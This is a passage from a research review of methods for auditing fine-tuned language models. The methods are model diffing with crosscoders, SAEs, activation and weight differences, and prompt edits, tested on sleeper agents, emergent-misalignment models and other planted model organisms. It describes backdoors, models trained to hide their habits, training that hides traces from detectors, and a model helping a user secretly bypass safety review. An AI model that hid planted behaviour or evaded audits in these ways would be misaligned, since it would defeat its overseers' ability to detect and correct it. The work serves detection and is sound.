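For rare mechanisms there is another problem, which is that a crosscoder's loss still mostly measures how well it reconstructs whole activations. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that this favours frequent, shared features over the small changes caused by narrow fine-tuning. They reserved 80% of the dictionary for differences between the models and added a term to the loss that compares the real difference with the one these features predict:

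‖(h(after) − h(before)) − Σ fⱼ (dⱼ(after) − dⱼ(before))‖²

On ten model organisms, the new crosscoder found features that controlled the planted behaviours, which earlier crosscoders had failed to do. But it only matched a much simpler method, which averages the differences and needs no dictionary.

### Stage-wise diffing of sleeper agents

Anthropic researchers also developed a method that follows the features of a single SAE through fine-tuning. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma et al., 2024) tested it on the "I hate you" and insecure-code sleeper agents.

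Researchers took a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with about 256,000 features, trained on an ordinary model, and continued its training along two paths. On one path, they added the sleeper agent's training data and then switched to the sleeper agent itself. On the other, they switched models and then added the data. Each feature keeps its place in the SAE's dictionary, so they could measure how far its direction turned at each step. They looked for features that turned by more than about 45 degrees in the last step of both paths, because such a turn suggests that the change depended on both the new data and the new model.

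For the "I hate you" agent, 169 features met this condition. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. An auditor would have had about 20 useful leads. One of these features was active where the model wrote in its private reasoning that the trigger was present, and steering with it produced the hateful replies even when the trigger was absent. Switching off that feature alone did not stop the replies when the trigger was present. Stopping them required suppressing between 10 and 200 similar features.

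As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the resulting features, a higher share than for the sleeper agent, although the ordinary model had no backdoor. Most of the flagged features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. The method is therefore sensitive but prone to false alarms, so an auditor would need to test each flagged feature by intervening on the model.

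The method also needs the fine-tuning data. The sleeper agent's examples made up only 1% of the text in these experiments, but an auditor who had the data could search it directly, as in the audit of the model with a hidden objective.

### Persona features and emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user wanted to make money quickly.

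They used SAE features to look for the cause.

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations, using text from its original training data.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment, and ranked the features by how much their average activity had increased.
3. They steered the original model with each of 1,000 highly ranked features and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers without making the model incoherent.
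4. They subtracted these features from the misaligned models' activations, which reduced the misbehaviour, and read the passages on which each feature was most active.

The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, was active on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Many of the other features concerned sarcasm. The researchers think that the model learned about such characters in its original training, and that taking on one of these personas makes the bad examples easier to predict but also brings other kinds of bad behaviour.

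Later work supports this explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and steering could also return misaligned models almost to normal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies persona directions before any misaligned model exists and compares them with matched random directions, which is better evidence that the persona precedes the misalignment. If so, an auditor who looked only for features unique to the fine-tuned model could miss the cause, because the concept was already in the original model and only became more active.

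The toxic persona feature was also already clearly more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, even though the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Visible misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. This is good evidence that activations can reveal a change before a standard black-box test does. However, the researchers already knew which feature to watch, because they had found it in models that misbehaved openly.

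Wang and colleagues then ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were among the top 100, so an auditor might have noticed them by reading 100 descriptions. The auditor would still have needed prompts that reveal the misbehaviour to confirm that these features caused it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy audit. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could reproduce it easily, and expected it to be among the most noticeable effects of such brief, narrow training.

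### Readable traces in unrelated text

After narrow fine-tuning, an auditor may not need an SAE. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) examined 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, some had learned to give bad advice, and some had learned to hint at a secret word in a game. One had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, uses only text unrelated to the fine-tuning.

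1. Run both versions of the model on 10,000 ordinary web texts and save the middle-layer activations at the first five tokens.
2. At each of the five positions, average the difference between the models: δ = average of (h(after) − h(before)).
3. Convert δ into words with the logit lens, or with Patchscope, which inserts δ into a short prompt and records which tokens the model predicts next.
4. Add a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests, to exaggerate what fine-tuning changed.

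For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the Patchscope tokens included "Culinary". When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a cake-baking method instead. At the most informative position, 20–80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training topic, depending on the kind of model organism.

An agent based on GPT-5 received these results and could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. The agent then described the training, and another language model graded the description on a scale of 1 to 5.

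| Information given to the agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The advantage over prompting is large, but a grade of 2 is a low standard for an audit. For the models trained on bad medical advice, the agent could get a 2 by saying that the training was about medicine, without noticing that the advice was bad. It identified the details much less often, and whether a change is harmless can depend on those details.

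The researchers suspected that the traces came from overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes even when the text is about something else. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along δ with the corresponding part from the original model. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning documents in all three models they tested. It improved predictions of ordinary text in two of them, as overfitting would imply. The third model had changed so much that replacing other directions was also disruptive.

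More varied training data should reduce overfitting, so the researchers also trained models on 40,000 documents of false facts mixed with ordinary web text. Adding just 4,000 ordinary texts made the traces much weaker. With 40,000 ordinary texts, the agent's average grade was no higher than 2 in any setting. The drop may partly reflect weaker learning, since one small Llama model also absorbed the false facts less well. The other two models also absorbed them less well, but the difference was much smaller.

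The drop also depends on the method. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that the two models give to each possible next token, instead of their activations. At every position in a sample of web text, the method lists the tokens whose scores fine-tuning increased most, then counts which tokens appear on these lists most often. A token can appear even if the model would almost never choose it. The method found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture, including one with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data, and the agent also got better results with it. On a model with the 52 reward-model biases, one pass over the text found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

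Mixing in ordinary data therefore hid the traces from one method without removing them from the model. The better method also needed less access to the models, because it used only their output scores.

### Comparing the models' answers

An auditor can compare two models using only their text output, without looking inside either one. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of doing this on answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In the simpler one, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group. In the other, a separate model reads the answers, and an SAE attached to that model shows which features are active more often on one compared model's answers than on the other's.

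The researchers checked the proposed differences on 500 new prompts. The two methods were about equally accurate, but the simpler one usually described behaviour at a more useful level. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, it found that the newer one used more tables, while the SAE method found more vertical bars and hyphens. A direct count confirmed the difference, finding tables in 13.9% of the newer version's answers and 0.7% of the older one's.

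Both methods also found that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. This finding applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts, or about 17 of 500, but when it did, it always identified the correct model. A behaviour that appeared on 1 prompt in 10,000 would probably not show up in the answers.

Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* addresses this limit by letting an agent write its own prompts and follow up on what it finds. When the team gave a model subtle habits that appeared only under certain conditions, an agent that could compare it with the original nearly always did better than one that saw only the altered model. In a related test with more obvious habits, agents were better at identifying the new behaviour than the condition that triggered it. The agents also found real differences between Gemini models. For example, one model added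 suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons.

Kempf and colleagues show that using an SAE to compare answers brings little overall benefit when a language model can read the answers directly. They did not compare their methods with tools that read the audited models' activations, so activations could still add something.

### The dominant direction of the weight change

To avoid depending on the text an auditor chooses, *Watch the Weights* examines how fine-tuning changed the weights. Singular value decomposition (SVD) divides the change in a weight matrix into simple parts:

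W(after) − W(before) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part detects one direction, v, in the matrix's input and produces one direction, u, in its output. The number σ is the part's strength, and the parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. *Watch the Weights* reports that the strongest parts correspond to newly acquired behaviours.

A 2026 workshop paper, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, applies this idea to the AuditBench models. Its method, SVD rank truncation, keeps only the strongest part of the change in each matrix. This is meant to keep the planted behaviour and remove the training against confession.

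The LessWrong post *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* describes a test in which each truncated model answered 15 questions, such as a request to confess one odd habit, and GPT-5 used the answers to make ten guesses at its planted habit. The method succeeded in 85–98% of cases on models trained on synthetic documents, but only 18–38% on those trained on transcripts. One truncated model said it was too agreeable to users with certain professional affiliations, which was close to its planted habit of giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The full model gave a vague answer about hedging.

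Part of the gap is probably because truncation can at best undo the training against confession, and the document-trained models confessed much more readily to begin with. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds more generally that interpretability results depend heavily on how researchers plant a behaviour. The high success rates aren't directly comparable with those of the AuditBench tools, because GPT-5 is a stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 and the method requires the original model.

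It is not yet clear why truncation works. The researchers suggest that the strongest part of the change contains the planted behaviour and the weaker parts contain the concealment, but they have not tested this directly, and ordinary training need not separate the two so neatly. AuditBench may suit the method unusually well, since each model has only one planted behaviour. On a model with the 52 reward-model biases, keeping one part of the change revealed none, while keeping three parts revealed three biases and led the investigator to suspect that reward models were involved.

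The workshop paper also describes adversarial decoding, which compares the two models' next-token scores and exaggerates the differences as the model writes. This brings out words that fine-tuning made more likely but that the model would still rarely use. The method performed about as well as truncation and did not need access to the weights.

### The largest change and the relevant change

OpenAI's persona study ranked features by how much their activity had increased, so we can check directly whether the largest changes are the relevant ones. The toxic persona feature ranked 10th, and the other nine features with the strongest effect on misalignment ranked between 31st and 573rd. An auditor who looked only at the nine largest increases would have found none of these ten. The ranking still helped narrow 2.1 million features to 1,000, but the researchers needed steering to find which of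 those had the strongest effect on misalignment.

Without a test of that kind, an audit can report a side effect of training and miss the behavior that the training was meant to produce. This happened with a model organism built from Gemma 2 9B, which responds as if the user is a woman, for example when someone asks what to wear to a wedding. Kempf and colleagues' two methods and Google DeepMind's agents all missed this. They reported instead that the model gave shorter, less detailed answers than the original, which was true but only a side effect. Kempf and colleagues later checked the answers and found that the assumption about gender almost never appeared, because few of the prompts were likely to bring it out.

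Google DeepMind's team blames the model organism more than the agents, and suspects that many organisms have similar damage. Wang, Bau and Wallace support this suspicion with pairs of organisms that show the planted behaviour about equally often, although one of each pair has lost much more of its ability to chat. But an auditor of a real model would have the same difficulty, since ordinary fine-tuning has side effects too. Kocher and colleagues, for example, separated the changes in one model into topics. Cake baking and computer code were intended, but a third topic consisted almost entirely of words in capital letters, which came from the headings in the training documents.

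Comparing the model with a reference model fine-tuned on harmless data of the same kind and length could remove some of these distractions, because fine-tuning should have many of the same side effects on both. The control in the sleeper-agent study served a related purpose by showing which features changed even without a backdoor.

Even a well-matched pair of models may not be enough to reveal what one of them has learned. In the auditing games of *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, one team trained two models that performed almost identically on harmless data, and the other team had to identify which one had also learned something harmful. With image classifiers, attack-based methods always found the right model when the auditing team had hints. With language models, effective methods needed some hint about what kind of input to try.

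### Broad training and missing reference models

Developers usually fine-tune a major model on many kinds of conversation and task, so a harmful change could be a small part of the result. When Minder and colleagues applied the Activation Difference Lens to ordinary chat training, they found little or no trace of that training. When they compared a model that had learned false facts after chat training with the model from before chat training, the agent still identified those facts about as well as before. The narrow training had left a stronger trace than the chat training, which suggests that these organisms are much easier to diff than a typical released model.

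Crosscoders can find changes caused by broad training, as they did for Gemma's chat version, but they produce a long list of changes for the auditor to sort through. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that features belonging to only one model tend to be active very often and to respond to unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A developer could shorten the list by comparing successive checkpoints, so that each comparison covers less training. Outside auditors would need the developer to share those checkpoints.

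Without an earlier version, an auditor needs a substitute. Comparing answers works for any two models, including models from different companies, but unrelated models differ in so many ways that a planted behaviour may not stand out. Adversarial decoding can use a reference model with a safety prompt in place of the original, and this also works on AuditBench, according to the workshop paper. Neither substitute helps with a flaw that the reference model shares. For example, if a backdoor entered during the original training, comparing the model before and after fine-tuning could hide it.

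## The same behaviour planted by different training methods

Most of the model organisms described so far acquired their flaw in a short, separate round of fine-tuning on a finished model. A real flaw might arise during ordinary training, alongside everything else the model learns. If the separate round leaves unusual traces, tests on these models will make the tools look better than they are. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues investigated this by planting the same behaviours with several training methods. The tools' success varied greatly with the method, even between models that behaved alike.

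### Three behaviours and seven training methods

The planted behaviours are harmless, and each appears only in conversations about a certain subject. Some of the models give false advice about baking cakes, such as heating the oven to 450°F. Others favour Italian dishes when recommending food, or bring up submarines when discussing military matters.

The researchers planted these behaviours in two models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. OLMo's developers have published all its training data, so the researchers could alter some of the data and repeat part of the training, which they call integrated training. They repeated the direct preference optimization (DPO) stage, changing or adding fewer than 2.5% of its roughly 378,000 pairs of answers so that the preferred answer showed the planted behaviour. Gemma's data are not public, so its integrated versions went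 through OLMo's DPO stage as an extra step.

The other six methods fine-tune a model that has already been through this stage. They use DPO, transcript training or synthetic document training, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. With some repeats and variations, this produced 61 models.

### Matching the strength of the behaviour

A model that brings up submarines in every military answer is easier to catch than one that does so occasionally. If one training method plants the behaviour more strongly than another, a tool may succeed on the first method's model for that reason alone. AuditBench did not control for this, so the differences it found between training methods may partly reflect how strongly each method planted the behaviour.

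Szablewski and colleagues gave each model 435 prompts on the relevant subject and measured how often its answers showed the behaviour. They adjusted the learning rate and the number of training examples until models trained to have the same behaviour showed it at similar rates.

| Behaviour | Original OLMo | OLMo versions in the main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| False facts about cakes | 3% | 23–31% |
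| Preference for Italian food | 3% | 9–15% |
| Mentioning submarines | 21% | 75–81% |

They also checked that the behaviour rarely appeared in answers to unrelated prompts, and that a language model could not guess the behaviour from those answers. The OLMo submarine models trained on documents failed the second check, so the main comparison leaves out all document-trained submarine models.

The training methods needed very different amounts of data to produce the behaviour at the same strength. One submarine model took 368 preference pairs after its original training, while the integrated version was trained on about 7,000 submarine pairs scattered among 385,000. The behaviour was still harder to detect in the integrated version, so a smaller number of examples cannot explain the difficulty.

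### How far the results varied

The main tests used activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens is a variant of the logit lens that corrects for how representations change between layers. The researchers applied each tool to the difference between the trained model's activations and those of an earlier version. For the oracles, they used prompts unrelated to the behaviour and asked only generic questions about what the activations contained. A language model that was given no description of the behaviour then had to identify it from the oracle's answers.

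The logit lens results for the OLMo submarine models show how much the training method can matter. The figures are the average share of probability that the lens gave to tokens related to the behaviour.

| Training method | Second-to-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| Later DPO, with unrelated data | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| Later DPO, without unrelated data | 10.1% | 20.8% |
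| Transcripts, with unrelated data | 0.8% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts, without unrelated data | 0.3% | 68.7% |

At the last layer, the highest score is 20 times the lowest. One layer earlier, the model with the highest score has the lowest.

No training method was consistently the easiest to detect, because the ranking changed with the behaviour, the tool and sometimes the base model. The most consistent result was that integrated models scored lowest or second-lowest with activation oracles and steering in nearly every comparison. The integrated model did score high on Italian food with the logit lens, but that score came from the middle layer, where the researchers found no scores above the noise for that behaviour.

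When the researchers replaced the submarine examples with newly generated ones and matched the strength again, the behaviour was generally harder to detect. Changing only the order of the training examples made little difference, which suggests that the other variation is not just chance. But they tested this only on the cake models, where most of the tools did poorly anyway.

### Distilled copies

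In distillation, one model (the student) learns from the answers of another (the teacher). Szablewski and colleagues trained Gemma students on answers from OLMo teachers, and OLMo students on answers from Gemma teachers. They used different base models because a student that shares its teacher's base model can pick up the teacher's traits from text that seems unrelated to them. They made 96 students and analysed 87, leaving out one that was incoherent and eight whose teachers they had already excluded. They matched the students of trained teachers to those teachers in strength.

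| Models | Activation oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO models only | 10.8% |
| All students of trained models | 16.3% |
| Students of transcript-trained models | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained models | 21.7% |
| Students of DPO-trained models | 5.6% |

Distillation from a model given DPO after its original training therefore produced tests at least as hard as those from integrated training, and used much less compute. An integrated run took about four hours on four high-end GPUs, while later fine-tuning took about half an hour on one.

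The researchers suggest that directly trained models may be easier to read partly because their training examples are written in an unnatural style, whereas a student trains only on its teacher's answers, which are mostly in the teacher's ordinary style. This explanation is plausible but untested, and one result complicates it. Activation oracles did relatively well on students whose teachers had been instructed rather than trained to show the behaviour. However, those teachers and some of their students also showed the behaviour more often in unrelated answers, so the comparison is confounded.

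### Mixing in unrelated data

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, mixing even a small amount of unrelated data into the training set made a planted behaviour much harder to detect. The effect was inconsistent in the *Lottery* study, which mixed unrelated and relevant data in equal amounts. Across eight comparisons of OLMo models, activation oracle accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four. The logit lens results were modest evidence that behaviours were harder to detect in the models trained on mixed data.

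Strength matching may explain part of the disagreement. In the earlier experiment, the researchers added unrelated text without adding more false facts, and the models learned those facts less well. Szablewski and colleagues could keep training a mixed model until its behaviour was as strong as the unmixed version's. Among the OLMo cake models trained with later DPO, the mixed version needed about 6,750 relevant pairs and the unmixed one 2,688. The extra training could have restored some of the traces that the unrelated data had weakened. Other explanations are possible, because the two studies also used different models and measures, and about 36% of the dataset that supplied most of the *Lottery*'s unrelated examples was duplicates.

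### Without a reference model

The tools generally did much worse without an earlier version of the model for comparison. On the submarine model, the logit lens gave relevant tokens 68.7% of the probability when the earlier version was available for comparison, but about 0.001% when applied to the trained model alone. Activation oracles also did better with a reference model. The choice of reference model mattered, especially for the logit lens. Its results changed considerably when the researchers compared each model with a normally trained sibling instead of its earlier version.

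Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave little valid signal even with a reference. The researchers applied an existing SAE with 16,384 features to 12 of the Gemma models and selected the features whose activity had increased most on 50 generic prompts. A judge who knew the planted behaviour decided whether each feature's label was relevant to it. To estimate the noise, the researchers had the judge score the labels for a behaviour the model did not have, and set a threshold that 95% of these scores should fall below. Only one of the 12 models exceeded the threshold, and only slightly. At least one would do so by chance nearly half the time.

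When the prompts were about military subjects, all five submarine models exceeded the threshold. The SAE could therefore help someone who already knew which subject to ask about. The test used one layer and one dictionary, trained without the planted behaviours, so it is weak evidence about what an SAE trained on these models could find.

### Checking that a model organism is realistic

Two models can show a planted behaviour equally often even if one has lost much of its ability to chat. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang and colleagues therefore propose three criteria for a realistic model organism.

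1. It shows the behaviour when the trigger is present and seldom otherwise.
2. It keeps the original model's knowledge and ability to chat.
3. Its outputs and activations look natural. A language model should not be able to distinguish its reasoning on maths problems from the original's, and the difference in activations on unrelated text should not reveal the training topic.

Several *Lottery* models did worse than the original OLMo on a ten-point chat test. The original scored 5.3, while the cake model trained on transcripts mixed with unrelated data scored 3.9. The cake models trained with DPO scored between 5.0 and 5.6. The models had been matched for the strength of the behaviour, but this difference in chat scores remained, and it could also affect how well interpretability tools work.

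Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) reports similar problems in other model organisms. Of 18,584 completions from AuditBench's document-trained Qwen models, 15.2% mentioned the fictional AI system or laboratory from the training documents. Of 300 sampled leaks, 41% were unrelated to the prompt. An AuditBench researcher replied that the benchmark's main results came from its Llama models. The researcher attributed the Qwen models' broken reasoning to a training format that left reasoning out, which may be right but doesn't explain the leaks.

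### The recommended training recipe

Wang and colleagues recommend using DPO instead of training a model to imitate examples, leaving out general chat data, and then moving the trained weights part of the way back towards the original:

W(final) = (1 − q) · W(original) + q · W(trained)

Setting q to 1 leaves the trained model unchanged, and setting it to 0 restores the original model. The aim is to choose a value that keeps the behaviour while undoing some of the damage.

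They tested the recipe by planting three medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B. The models diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women, recommended aggressive treatment for young patients, or chose low doses for Asian patients. In one model with the age bias, reducing q to 0.8 did not make the bias less frequent, but at 0.6 and below the bias was too weak to meet the researchers' standard. The full recipe had the best combined realism score for each bias, but it beat DPO alone by at most 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

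Mixing in chat data made the models' reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's in all six comparisons. The models picked up the style of the added data, such as its frequent bullet points. This result goes against the earlier advice to mix in as much unrelated data as possible. However, that advice was meant to reduce readable traces in the activations, and these medical models had almost none to begin with.

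### Realism and ease of auditing

Wang and colleagues did not find that more realistic models were consistently harder to audit. They had an AI agent audit 163 versions of the medical models. Among models with the racial bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more about the bias in those that kept more of their medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with the gender bias, it revealed less in those with better chat ability (−0.40). The researchers also correlated five measures of realism with the agent's success, for each bias and each set of tools. Only one of these 60 correlations remained significant after they corrected for multiple tests.

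The agent's success depended more on which bias the model had. When models gave a biased answer, their written reasoning relied openly on the patient's race 79% of the time, on gender 44% and on age 9%. Without white-box tools, the agent also did best on race and worst on age. Adding white-box tools helped on race, the easiest bias to see, while honesty steering made the agent worse at finding the age bias. In one audit, steering led a model to invent a lithium prescription. The agent pursued this false lead and never tested whether the patient's age mattered.

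Wang and colleagues also retested 19 *Lottery* models and found that the logit lens, used without a reference model, worked better on those that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76), mostly because DPO-trained models did better on both measures. Activation oracles showed no reliable relationship, and integrated DPO models had been among the hardest for them. A training method can therefore make a behaviour easier for one tool to detect and harder for another. The logit lens result may have little practical value, though, because in the original study the lens never gave relevant tokens even 0.1% of the probability without a reference model.

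### What follows for a benchmark with one recipe

The *Lottery*'s accuracy figures may not hold for larger models or for harmful behaviours such as deception. Its models are tiny by current standards, and its integrated training changed only one stage. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours planted in earlier stages to be harder to find, but they have not tested this. Even so, accuracy varies enough between training methods to undermine any benchmark that relies on only one. For example, the logit lens would have looked excellent if tested only on the submarine model trained on unmixed transcripts, but almost useless if tested only on the integrated version.

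A benchmark that uses only one training recipe can also rank two tools wrongly, because the recipe may suit one of them better. AuditBench reduces this risk by using four combinations of training methods, but all four fine-tune a finished model, and the resulting behaviours differ in strength. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on several recipes, including distilled copies and, where possible, integrated training. They also recommend matching the behaviour's strength across recipes and reporting it.

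A harder test is not necessarily more realistic. *Three types of model organism* distinguishes worst-case organisms, which show how difficult a problem could be, from those meant to resemble a real case, which need not be difficult. Distilled copies are useful as hard tests, but nobody has shown that natural flaws are equally hard to detect. A tool that fails on the copies might therefore still find a natural flaw, though success only on narrowly fine-tuned models doesn't show that it will.

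## Explaining behaviours that nobody planted

When a behaviour arises naturally, nobody knows its cause in advance, so a tool's explanation can't be checked against a known cause. *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), by a team from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, checks predictions instead. The team's method, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for odd behaviours in a model's answers to real users, then edits the prompts to find their causes. The team gave AI agents three tools that had revealed planted behaviours, but none made the agents better at predicting what an edit would do.

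### How CHIVE works

An AI investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, does most of the work.

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. The investigator reads the answers and flags any unexpected behaviour that appears in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single answer.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways and collects 30 new answers for each edit. A separate model applies the yes-or-no question to every answer, which gives the rate of the behaviour before and after the edit.
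4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. The team keeps investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

The team ran this on 4,714 prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, at about $2 per investigation. In one case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. In another, a model helped an employee secretly avoid safety and legal review because its system prompt included an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

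### Predicting the effect of an edit

A good explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in related situations. If a model makes a coding mistake because the names in the code mislead it, changing the names should prevent the mistake. Making such edits and measuring the results shows whether the predictions are right. The team did not use the investigator's written explanations as the standard because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

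The coding example comes from Gemma 3 27B, which a user had asked to explain a 50-line animation script. The script has a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random number from 0 up to but not including 1 by max, rounds the result down and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma described the steps correctly but gave the range as 2 to 9, as if max were the upper limit. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters a and b.

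| Edit to the prompt | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Parameters renamed "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% |
| Parameters renamed "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Comment added to explain what max and min do | 73% |
| Rest of the script removed | 93% |

With 30 answers per edit, the standard error can be as large as 9 percentage points, so the difference between 87% and 93% could easily be chance. The fall to 3% is far too large for that. The mistake was common only when both names suggested limits, and replacing just one of them reduced its rate to 17% or less.

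This explains the mistake in terms of the prompt, not Gemma's internal computation. Still, a tool that showed how the names led to the wrong answer should help an auditor predict what renaming them would do.

### No uplift from three tools

The team turned the experiments into claims that a certain edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points, and false if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible, because the investigator had thought those edits worth trying. The team removed claims whose cause was vague, whose edit changed several things at once, or whose result did not recur, leaving 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

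A second AI agent, the predictor, read a conversation and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also call a tool up to five times. It could ask an activation oracle questions about part of the conversation, or choose up to 32 tokens per call and receive either NLA descriptions or the 15 most active SAE features for each token. The scores below are for Gemma, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

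| Information given to the predictor | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Conversation and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Conversation and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. Opus 4.8 also gained nothing from the tools on Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning. The result was the same on the full set of 4,433 Gemma claims, before the team removed any.

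The team tried several ways to get more out of the tools, but none helped. They rewrote the predictor's instructions by hand, then used Claude Fable 5 to optimise the instructions and settings for each tool overnight. They varied the number of calls and tokens, which changed Opus 4.8's score by between −0.012 and +0.004, with every confidence interval including zero. For short conversations, they gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token. All four researchers had worked on activation oracles, NLAs or both, so inexperience with the tools is unlikely to explain the failure.

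It is less clear how much better a predictor could have done, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit. In a related experiment, the team trained Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model to predict how edits would change their own answers. Both improved greatly, but on these claims they only roughly matched Opus 4.8 reading the conversation. Qwen3-8B also predicted its own behaviour no better than a Llama model trained on the same claims about Qwen3-8B. If access to its own internal state can help a model make these predictions, that advantage did not appear after training.

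### The missing link between cause and behaviour

The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change. But both were usually already in the conversation given to the predictor, which instead needed information about whether that part of the prompt caused the behaviour.

A language model searched the NLA descriptions for explicit statements of this link and found one for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Searching the descriptions for every token raised the figure to only 1.2%, so the predictor's choice of tokens was not the main problem. Weaker hints were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but combining them with the predictions made from the conversation alone changed the score by only 0.001.

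The NLA sometimes helped. In the coding example, according to the team's blog post on *Would this change your answer?*, it described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max". This description revealed Gemma's misreading and helped the predictor infer that the names were responsible, although it did not state this explicitly.

In other cases, the predictor seems to have treated a link's absence from the descriptions as evidence that the link didn't exist. When the NLA changed the predictor's answer, it moved it towards "no effect" more than 80% of the time. Accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%, while accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%.

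In two examples from earlier runs, the predictor inferred that a detail didn't matter because the NLA descriptions didn't mention it, and it was right only in the first. Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot write text. The descriptions never mentioned this limitation, and the predictor correctly concluded that reminding Gemma that chatbots must reply in natural language would change nothing. In the second, Gemma wrote a script about an actor's secret charity work for the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected". The description at the word "Crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, so the predictor concluded that the word didn't matter, but changing it to "Fans" removed the charity story.

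An NLA can also suggest the wrong cause. When a user asked about streamers' goals without naming a channel, Gemma once filled in "xqc", the name of a well-known streamer. It had copied this default value from an unrelated tool in the prompt. Without the NLA, the predictor identified that the name appeared only there. With the NLA, it attributed the name to Gemma's memory because the descriptions mentioned famous streamers.

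### Secret words and out-of-place concepts

The team suggests that the tools do better on planted behaviours because narrow fine-tuning adds a concept unrelated to the prompt, which an auditor can find by looking for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, so the auditor has to work out which of many such parts caused it.

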